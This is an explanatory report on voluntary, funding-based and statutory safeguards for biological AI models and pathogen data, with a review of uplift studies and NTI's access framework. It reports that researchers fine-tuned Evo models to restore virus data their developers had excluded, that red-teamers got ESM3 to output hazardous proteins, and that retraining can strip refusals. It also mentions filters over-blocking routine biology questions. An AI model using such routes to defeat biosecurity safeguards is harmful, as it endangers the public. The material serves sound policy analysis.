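# Voluntary and mandatory safeguards for AI models and datasets in sensitive scientific research

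## What is being protected, and what are the three ways to protect it?

Dual-use research is done for a beneficial purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. In gene therapy, for example, researchers use a harmless virus to carry a corrective gene into a patient's cells. An AI model that designs better viruses for this purpose would help patients. But in *AI and biosecurity*, a policy article published in *Science* in August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues pointed out that the same model could help someone design a more harmful virus, one that evades the immunity vaccines provide.

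Laboratories have faced this problem for decades, but the people who wrote their safety rules were mostly thinking of rooms, freezers and samples. With AI, part of the hazard is in files that anyone can copy, though few files raise concern. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield, proposes legal controls on some pathogen data but would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. The dispute is over who should control access to the small remainder and how binding those controls should be.

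### Two kinds of model

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Evo 2, for instance, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from every domain of life. A user gives such a model a sequence and gets back another sequence or a score. A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, is trained mainly on text and code, and a scientist can use it to search the literature, plan an experiment or find out why one failed.

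Developers can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests because a question in ordinary language often hints at what the person wants. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a biological AI model does not represent intent and cannot refuse anything. A protein fragment looks the same whether a vaccine designer or an attacker typed it in. Safety for these models therefore depends mostly on the controls around them.

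The two kinds of model increasingly work together. An agent, a general-purpose model that plans a task in steps and operates other software, can run a biological AI model as one of its tools. Chan and colleagues note that such a combination can be more capable than the underlying model and may give help that the model alone would withhold, so they want evaluators to test the combined system.

### Where someone can control access

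Safeguards can apply at five points between a laboratory's measurements and a physical molecule: the data, model training, the release of model weights, the use of a hosted model, and DNA synthesis.

A dataset needs controls before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards and a single dataset can train any number of models. Under managed access, the owner can limit the data to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, and their use is usually monitored. A stricter option is a trusted research environment, a secure computing facility where approved users run their code on the data and take away only results that have been checked.

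Developers can leave hazardous data out of a model's training data so that the model does not learn from it, a practice called data exclusion. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, lists excluding virus and toxin data as an option that "might" prevent dangerous designs.

The weights are the numbers that a model has learned. Once a developer releases them openly, anyone can download them, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model or supervise its use. Chan and colleagues observe that monitoring, revocation and output screening all depend on the developer still running the model. Releasing weights can also undo the protection gained by excluding dangerous training data, as happened with Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the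 group of organisms that includes animals and plants), then published the weights, as academics usually do. Bloomfield and colleagues reported in 2024 that, within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses that infect humans, supplying the kind of data its developers had left out. The viruses came from a benign family, and no harm followed.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests. The developer can check who the users are, keep logs, limit the volume of requests, block an output, or shut the service down.

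The last point for safeguards is when a digital design is made into physical DNA, which most people order from a supplier. Synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before the supplier makes the DNA. NTI's list includes having design software attach a signed record of how a sequence was created, which suppliers could use in their checks. Some scientists have argued that control at this point is enough, since digital information is harmless by itself. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues disagreed. They supported a legal duty to screen, but thought that screening alone could not remove the risk and that the most advanced models also needed review.

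### Voluntary guidance, funding conditions and mandatory rules

Rules at any of these points can be more or less binding. Voluntary guidance is a standard or pledge with no legal penalty for ignoring it. A funding condition is part of a grant or contract, and the funder enforces it mainly through its control of the money. A mandatory rule is a law or regulation. Five questions help distinguish these three types.

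| | Voluntary guidance | Funding condition | Mandatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Those who choose to sign or follow it | Those who accept the funder's money | Everyone within its scope, whoever pays for the work |
| Who sets the standard? | A professional community, a company or an advisory body | The funder | A legislature, usually with a regulator to fill in the detail |
| Who checks? | Mostly the signatories themselves | The grantee's own institution, then the funder | A regulator or licensing body |
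| What follows a breach? | Damage to reputation | Loss of the grant and exclusion from later ones | Fines, loss of a licence or prosecution |
| Who can change it? | Its authors; any signatory can also walk away | The funder, or the government that directs it | The legislature, or the regulator within its powers |

The third row of the middle column needs some explanation because science funders are unusual regulators. Bloomfield (2025), writing about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), says funders exert power through funding, data and prestige, and finds them more inclined than ordinary regulators to let the regulated community police itself. A funding condition can therefore look strict but leave most of the checking to a committee at the researchers' own institution.

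The last row has mattered in practice. American universities had prepared for a federal policy on dual-use research that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May the president signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement came more than fourteen months later, on 20 July 2026. Congress did not vote on any of these changes. A statute is harder to change, which protects it from sudden reversal but also makes it harder to keep up to date, so Bloomfield and colleagues wanted regulators to have some limited freedom to redefine which models a law covers.

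### One dataset under a pledge, a grant and a statute

Suppose a laboratory measures how each of several thousand mutations in a virus that infects humans changes the virus's ability to escape antibodies, and wants to publish the full table of results. Vaccine designers could use the table to prepare for future variants. The worry is that an AI developer could also use it as training data. A genome sequence alone is a poor guide to what a virus does, because the biology linking the two is so complicated, whereas the table pairs each mutation with its effect. In the 2026 proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore assume that measurements of function contribute more to dangerous capabilities than sequences alone do. They admit that this assumption needs testing, since several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

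The closest real example of protection by pledge came out of an October 2023 summit on AI in protein design. More than 170 heads of research teams signed the pledge in 2024, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. They promised to refrain from research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies", as quoted in UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. They also promised to report research practices that concern them and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

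If the head of the university laboratory has signed the pledge, she has to decide for herself whether publication is likely to enable misuse. She might consult colleagues and choose managed access, or she might decide that the table's value for vaccines outweighs the danger and post it. Other signatories could object, but nobody could fine her or make her take the data down. Her university has made no commitment, because scientists signed as individuals. Likewise, a privately funded company is not a party to the pledge, even if some of its scientists signed. Commercial secrecy is probably more likely than the pledge to keep the company's table off the internet.

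The U.S. government's replacement policy of July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is an example of a **grant condition**. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have grave consequences for society. One of the seven is disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effect of a vaccine, so the ban might apply to the mutation experiment.

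At a university that seeks federal money for the project, the lead scientist first attests in writing whether the experiment might meet the definition. If it might, she and a review committee of at least five people weigh its risks and benefits. Before any award they draw up a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, and an independent federal body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The plan can cover information as well as laboratory work, for example by requiring her to alert a journal before she submits the paper. If the approved plan restricts the table and she posts it anyway, she has broken the terms of the grant. She and the university could lose their current funding and up to five years' eligibility for federal life-science money. (Much of this machinery is still under construction: universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.)

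The condition is limited in two ways. First, it applies to the experiment and only indirectly to the data. If the laboratory had generated its table entirely on a computer (in silico), the policy would not prohibit the work unless a country or organisation on a government list of concern took part. Second, the federal prohibition does not apply if a private foundation pays for the experiment at the same university, although the university must still assess the work and, if it falls under the definitions, report it to its main federal funder once a year.

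Companies that take federal life-science money face the same duties as universities. A company that takes none is "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may hurt its chances of winning federal grants and contracts later. A firm that never intends to apply for them can ignore this encouragement. The policy acknowledges in a footnote on its first page that stopping such research at every American organisation would require a further statute.

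**Under a statute.** No American statute of this kind covers the table. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports that the United States has no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. A 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues suggests what such a statute might require. An independent board would write the classification rules. The lead scientist would assign the planned data to one of five Biosecurity Data Levels before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review her choice by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal decisions to an independent body. At the upper levels, the table would go into a trusted research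 environment, where vaccine researchers could apply to work on it.

All of this would apply equally to the company and the university, and anyone who evaded it would face whatever fine or prosecution the legislature had written into the law. The law would still apply only within the country's borders, so in the long run the proposal depends on other countries with large biological laboratories adopting similar rules.

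### How the categories blend

The table above separates the types of safeguard, but real rules often mix them, most clearly in DNA synthesis. According to the Congressional Research Service, suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agreed on a common protocol for screening orders, and requirements for federally funded research later incorporated that process. A scientist who signed the 2024 pledge and also holds a federal grant may therefore have made the same promise both voluntarily and as a condition of keeping her funding.

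Funders can also bind themselves voluntarily. Those that join NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) agree to consider factors such as an applicant's biosafety training and the adequacy of the laboratory. Although joining is optional for the funder, its promise works as a condition for an applicant who needs the grant.

Conversely, a funding condition can acquire the force of law. The executive order of May 2025 requires every federal life-science grant and contract to state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, the federal statute against obtaining public money by deception. A university that falsely certifies its compliance therefore risks a lawsuit as well as the loss of its grant. This let the White House use an existing penalty without new legislation, but the penalty applies only to those who accept the funding.

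### How much a pledge can carry

In a 2024 article, Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the protein designers' commitments, which two of them had signed as supporters, but concluded that voluntary commitments "cannot stand alone". They argued that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect volunteers in medical research or to keep live Ebola virus safe in the laboratory. They doubted that developers could assess their own models well, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, few developers know much about biosecurity, and the field has no standard way to evaluate the risk.

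The law they wanted was narrow. It would require an independent evaluation before release for models trained on very large amounts of biological data using more than about 10²⁶ calculations. A legal trigger like this, based on the amount of computing used in training, is called a compute threshold. The law would also cover smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible, such as new data linking the genes of viruses to a capacity for pandemic spread. A model trained on the invented mutation table might well qualify. The evaluators would start from a presumption of openness, and private companies would also have to comply.

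The Ebola comparison is weaker than it looks because live virus, unlike a model's output, is dangerous in itself. The article acknowledged that the biological models of 2024 might not yet be able to help much in creating a pandemic pathogen. It argued for having the law ready before they could.

In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, a 2025 article in *Trends in Biotechnology*, Lu and Lewis argue that the dual-use framing leads policymakers to weigh total risks against total benefits and then ask how to suppress the worst risks at the least cost. They object that this overlooks which benefits the public wants and who will pay for them, since the market may underfund work such as new antibiotics and treatments for ultra-rare diseases. Lu and Lewis still take the danger seriously. Their case study is a drug-discovery model that proposed more than 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly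 toxic after its developers reversed what it rewarded.

They do not reject compulsion either. They write that governments could require developers to test models against shared benchmarks and to follow the community's own norms for design and release, which would make voluntary guidance mandatory. The disagreement with the 2024 article is therefore narrower than the titles suggest, and much of it is about who bears the cost. Lu and Lewis want governments to provide central testing because leaving it to developers can burden innovation. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* similarly judges the governance of leading AI models too dependent on voluntary restraint, but warns that overreaching regulation could slow biomedical research.

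The laboratory with the mutation table needs to know whether a restriction comes with the means to keep using the data. Lu and Lewis want public money spent on making good use of biological AI as well as on guarding against it. The 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues goes partway towards this by having Congress pay for a trusted research environment, because small laboratories could not otherwise afford to comply.

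## How dangerous are these models, and do their safeguards work?

Restrictions on data and models slow researchers down and limit their access, so they are justified only if they prevent enough harm. That depends on how much the models could add to an attacker's abilities and whether a given safeguard removes that help. The evidence on both points is recent and patchy. The clearest demonstration of what biological AI models can design involves viruses that infect only bacteria, and the largest laboratory trial of general-purpose models tested systems from mid-2025.

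### Viruses designed by a model

King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, reported the first complete bacteriophage genomes designed with generative AI. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor. These genome language models learn to predict the next letter in a long stretch of DNA, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word, and can then write new sequences letter by letter.

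The team started from a natural phage, ΦX174, which has 11 genes and about 5,400 DNA letters and infects a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. They trained the models further on about 15,000 genomes from the same family of phages, generated thousands of candidates, and used other software to discard the implausible ones. They then had the most promising designs made as DNA and tested them in bacteria. Of 302 designs, 16 produced working phages, according to The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses*.

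Some of the 16 phages were more than light edits of ΦX174. One carried a packaging protein from a distant relative. When biologists had earlier put that protein into ΦX174, the phage could not reproduce, so the new genome probably survived because of up to 58 compensating changes elsewhere. The team also tested the phages against two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. A mixture containing the generated phages overcame both strains within two rounds of regrowth, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives still failed after five. The phages that succeeded were recombinations of two or three designs with a few new mutations, so they were products of ordinary evolution as well as the model. The result is encouraging for doctors who hope to treat drug-resistant infections with phages.

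The phage study shows much less about human pathogens. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, found no published case in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen from end to end and shown in the laboratory that it worked. A virus capable of causing a pandemic would have to spread between people, cause serious disease and get past existing immunity, and the phage experiments measured none of these. Patrick Cai, a synthetic biologist at the University of Manchester, considered the work a milestone but noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that the genomes were tiny compared with those of many viruses and all bacteria. According to research that Chan and colleagues review, longer sequences generated by Evo 2 so far lack much of the large-scale organisation of natural genomes.

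The designs also owed some of their success to the natural template. Even one that the team singled out for its novelty shared about 93% of its sequence with known phages. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work in an earlier version of the paper but complained that the paper lacked explicit baselines. Without them, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. One useful baseline would be a few hundred genomes made without AI by shuffling the sequences of ΦX174's natural relatives. If a similar share of those worked, the team's result would be better evidence that this phage tolerates changes to its genome than that Evo is good at designing genomes.

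Designs that stay close to nature are only partly reassuring, however. A near relative of a dangerous virus could also be dangerous, and Chan and colleagues point out that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern. The high failure rate may be a better reason for calm. King and colleagues could tolerate 19 in 20 designs failing because phages are safe and bacteria grow overnight, but nobody can test hundreds of candidate viruses for their ability to spread between people.

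### Novices in a laboratory

The main worry about general-purpose models is that they could let someone without training do work that once required a virologist. Researchers call the difference a model makes to its user "uplift". Early studies measured uplift using written tasks. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet. They also cite an exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, in which attack plans written with a model's help were no more viable than those written without it.

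In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment to test whether large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose models behind chatbots, help novices do biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

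For eight weeks, each participant spent four hours a day working without human help on five tasks: measuring small volumes, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

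The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success in all three core tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded in all three, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and that gap was larger still among those who attended nearly every session.

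Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, which is too few to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect.

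After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the results are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a gain of more than two and a half times. This analysis deserves less trust than the planned one because it was chosen after the trial, but its upper limit makes a fivefold or tenfold effect unlikely, at least for these people and these models. The participants with AI also tended to get further before they stalled, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

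The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

### Novices at a computer

AI had a much larger effect in another 2026 study, where all the work was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set eight groups of difficult questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, typically one each, either with or without AI.

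Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but their interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

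AI gave no advantage in a long virology design exercise, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone received the key published paper at the start, and finding it would have been the hardest part. The result is shaky because they also left out part of the instructions by mistake. But if their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding and sorting published research.

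### Why the results differ

Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain why the effect was larger on screen. Differences in the tasks probably explain it. The on-screen tasks ended with a correct answer, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out that answer by hand, notice when the cells look unhealthy and start again after a mistake. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

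The scoring was also stricter in the laboratory, where failing any one of three long tasks meant failing the main outcome. Novices could not always tell when a model was wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Even in the screen-based study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

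Neither study covers the models available in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Unlike people making a real attempt, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier. But they also lacked specialised software built around the models, which might have helped them. Since then, according to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic has said that its Claude Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and doing well on such tasks is different from helping a beginner through eight weeks of laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite a recent analysis arguing that the need for hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people claim. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than further argument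 about the old ones.

Trials with novices such as undergraduates also cannot measure how much AI would help a state programme or a well-equipped team. These groups may gain less in relative terms, because their people already know most of what the model could tell them. But Chan and colleagues argue that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands, since they have the staff, equipment and private data to use it.

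### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers of biological AI models have tested data exclusion more directly than any other safeguard. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed viral proteins from its training data. The developers of Evo 2, like those of the earlier Evo, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include all viruses that infect humans. They kept phages, which is why King and colleagues could use the model for their study.

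A model learns which changes survive natural selection by seeing many related sequences, so its predictions should be close to guesswork for a family of viruses excluded from its training data. The results fit this expectation. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the exclusion noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus tests. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting fitness (how well a virus with a given mutation can reproduce) for viruses that infect humans. King and colleagues, some of whom helped build Evo 2, go further and say that the exclusion prevents the pretrained model from designing such viruses at all.

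Their claim covers the model as released. As with Evo, other researchers later supplied the missing kind of data, and Evo 2 recovered some of the lost ability, including a modest ability to predict which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Excluding data from ESM3 did not fully prevent hazardous outputs either. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which researchers looking for weaknesses got the model to reproduce known hazardous proteins in a large share of attempts.

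A low test score is also weaker evidence than it seems that excluding data has removed a model's knowledge of virology. Chan and colleagues note that a model can solve some sequence-based tests using simple features, such as a sequence's length or mix of letters. These tests may therefore be poor measures of whether the model has learned any virology.

Excluding data from training still offers some protection, because getting round it takes suitable data, computing power and the skill to train a model, and many would-be attackers lack at least one of these. But it also hinders legitimate research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict viral fitness and immune escape and to speed up work on vaccines. A vaccine group that wants to do the same with Evo 2 faces the same gap in the model's training data as an attacker.

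### How far data limit what a model can do

Controls on data will protect more if a lack of data is what limits the models. The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), compared biology with chess. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules are fully known. Nobody knows all the rules of biology, so a model can learn them only from measurements that people have made.

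The National Academies judged that the models of the time could not reliably predict how easily a virus would spread, or design a new pathogen. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report, gives a lack of data as the main reason for this judgment. The protein-folding model AlphaFold depended on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. No comparable collection exists for the traits that make viruses dangerous. Databases hold millions of viral sequences, but few come with measurements of how infectious the virus is or how well it evades immunity. A large new dataset linking sequences to such traits would therefore be an early warning that AI capabilities were about to improve.

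The National Academies advised against governments keeping such data from AI developers. Nobody can tell from a neural network which features of its training data lead to a given prediction, so nobody can pick out in advance the data points that would teach a model about virulence while keeping those that would help it confirm that a vaccine's viral carrier is harmless. Governments would have to withhold large amounts of data, which the Academies considered impractical and more likely to hinder research. They recommended making more data public, with better records of where it came from.

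The narrower restrictions that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would avoid part of this objection, though someone would still have to decide beforehand which measurements are risky.

Some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, which also complicates the focus on measurements of function. These models can work because databases contain sequences from viruses that survived, so a new sequence that resembles them is more likely to be viable. King and colleagues relied on the same principle when they trained their models on phage genomes without fitness measurements. If sequences are enough, restricting new functional data would protect much less, because anyone can already download the genomes of many human viruses.

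The phage study also provides a hint that measurements of function could still matter. When the team grew the 16 phages together, a phage's resemblance to natural sequences did not predict how well it competed. Sequence data may therefore be enough to produce a working virus but not to show which version will work best. Sixteen phages in one strain of bacteria are weak evidence for a general rule about data, and Bloomfield and colleagues themselves ask for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what changes.

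### What remains once the weights are public

How well a safeguard works also depends on where the model runs. The table compares four safeguards before and after a developer releases the weights.

| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data exclusion | Weakens the model on the excluded subject for every user | Still limits casual users, but a skilled user with the right data can partly reverse it |
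| Managed access | Keeps out people who fail the checks, but not a trusted insider | Ends, because a copy needs no permission |
| Refusals | Stop some harmful requests to general-purpose models, and some harmless ones | Further training can remove them |
| Monitoring | Lets the developer notice misuse and close an account | Ends, because the developer no longer sees any use |

Data exclusion and trained refusals are built into a model's weights, so every copy has them. Some researchers are trying to make published weights resist further training that could undo these safeguards. Chan and colleagues describe a test on genomic models in which one such technique made retraining less effective, but informed attackers still recovered some of the restricted abilities.

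Many advanced AI tools for biology are already at least partly open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 advanced tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could obtain it, which suggests that many developers publish out of habit without assessing the risk. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* noted that the specially trained phage models are also free to download. Openness also benefits safety. Because Evo 2's weights were public, outside researchers could retrain it and find out how weak its data exclusion was.

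The evidence on hosted models is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards, and they conclude that the safeguards barely reduced dangerous use. But that figure would include anyone who never encountered a refusal. It shows that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom interfered with difficult test questions about biology, but not how they would handle an open request for help with a weapon. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not test this either, because it used models with the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) turned off.

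Developers have since tightened their filters, which has hindered some ordinary science. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers so strict that they blocked many routine biology questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. That figure alone doesn't show how many harmful requests get through, since a filter can reduce false blocks by becoming more lenient. Anthropic also says it has repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons.

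Chan and colleagues describe one set of tests in which a chatbot's refusals were a poor indicator of how risky its protein sequences were. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter an attacker better than an obvious refusal. That would be unsuitable for a service that scientists also use, because a vaccine researcher mistaken for an attacker would have no way of knowing that the answer was false.

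A trusted research environment can also keep a model in the same place as its data. In the NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health and genetic records from volunteers, scientists can build a model inside the secure workspace but cannot take it out. The National Academies doubted that this would suit the many biological datasets that developers use to train models elsewhere, but thought it showed that an institution could, if it had to, control everything from the data to the finished model and its users.

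## What have model developers done voluntarily?

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 chose to leave viruses out of their training data, though no regulator required it. Other developers have signed a pledge, screened their users or withheld a model's weights. Some of this work is careful, but little of it covers the small academic models that make up most of the field.

### What the protein designers promised

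Responsible AI x Biodesign, a 2024 pledge on AI and protein design, gained signatories quickly. It had more than 90 when its organisers presented it in Boston on 8 March, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154, and the total passed 170 before the end of the year.

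The signatories made ten commitments. They promised to avoid harmful research, report worrying practices, buy DNA only from suppliers that screen, and evaluate the risks of models that generate protein structures to a user's specification. They also agreed to promote research that helps in disease outbreaks and similar emergencies, according to *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

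The text gives signatories wide discretion over access to their models. The Decoder reported that they generally favour open access, so that other scientists can study and improve the tools, but accept that some systems may need restrictions if their risks are unresolved. In practice, each signatory decides whether a risk is unresolved. The group put more emphasis on checks at DNA synthesis.

The only check the Institute for Protein Design describes is the duty to report research practices that cause concern. This could work reasonably well among laboratories that know one another and review one another's papers, but it is less effective for laboratories that never signed. GeekWire noted that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, although DeepMind is a leader in the field and Google had published its own AI commitments.

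The signatories promised to review their commitments regularly. A workshop in January 2025 built on those commitments, and its report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommended actions for policymakers and funders as well as scientists.

### Data exclusion without a common rule

Data exclusion suits an academic laboratory that wants to publish its model. The developers make the decision once, before training, and then need no servers, user checks or staff to maintain it. They can also still meet their journal's openness requirements. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make data and tools openly available. Several developers told Carter and Butchello they had negotiated with publishers over what to hold back.

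Developers had little guidance on what to exclude, so each decided for itself. Carter and Butchello found few resources to help developers decide which tools pose a risk or what to do about it, and describe even the well-resourced developers' assessments as ad hoc and specific to their tools. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses according to the host they infect. The developers of the open version of ESM3 removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. A small foundation that Carter and Butchello interviewed, which supplies AI training datasets, removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins.

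These rules protect against different things. A rule based on a virus's host does not cover toxins, and one based on matches to known pathogens is limited by how complete the list of pathogens is. Other developers deliberately train their models on viral data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that researchers use mainly for pathogen-focused models.

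When one developer leaves out training data to remove a capability from its model, a similar model from another group may still have that capability. Either way, the omission makes work harder for legitimate users. A vaccine researcher comparing five models has to find out what each developer left out before she can tell whether a poor score is due to the method or the missing data.

A developer's choices also affect the models that others build from its model. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its database, about one in five, were made by further training an existing model, and 58 of those started from the ESM-2 family of protein models. If a base model lacks some knowledge, the models built from it will lack it too unless their developers add it. Agreement among the developers of a few popular base models might therefore achieve more than a pledge signed by hundreds of small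 groups.

### How NTI's framework matches users to tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI, which published it in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for developers, based on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework bases the strictness of user checks on how risky the tool is and how much of it the user receives. A user may download the full model, with its code, weights and training data, or only query a hosted copy through an application programming interface (API).

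The developer first sets the tool's risk level by considering how much it could help with any of the misuse scenarios for its category. Carter and Butchello list scenarios for eight kinds of biological tool, adapted from work by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. For a model that predicts the properties of pathogens, one scenario is identifying characteristics that could make a pathogen more virulent.

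Some features can then raise the level. A model trained on new experimental data may be able to do things that models trained on public data cannot. Models also deserve more caution if they work across many kinds of organism or produce designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have shown that those designs work. No formula combines these considerations. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with experts who understand weapons development and where attackers get stuck, but accept that many developers have neither the contacts nor the money for one.

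| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
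| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on what their variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above level 1, the API column is one step more lenient because the developer can still monitor how the model is used. Several interviewees thought that even counting a user's requests and looking for odd patterns would help. Carter and Butchello also argue that an API can reach more scientists than open weights, since its users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install the software.

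Evo 2 looks much like the example for level 2. Its developers let anyone download it, whereas the framework would require users to give at least a name and an affiliation. The phage experiments by King and colleagues might now justify a higher level, because they confirmed in the laboratory that designs from this family of models can work. The exclusion of human viruses is a reason against raising the level.

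Each higher level adds checks on users. At level 2, the developer automatically checks an applicant's email address or phone number and confirms that they belong to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. Applicants without an institutional email address can cite membership of a relevant group or explain their affiliation in another reasonable way.

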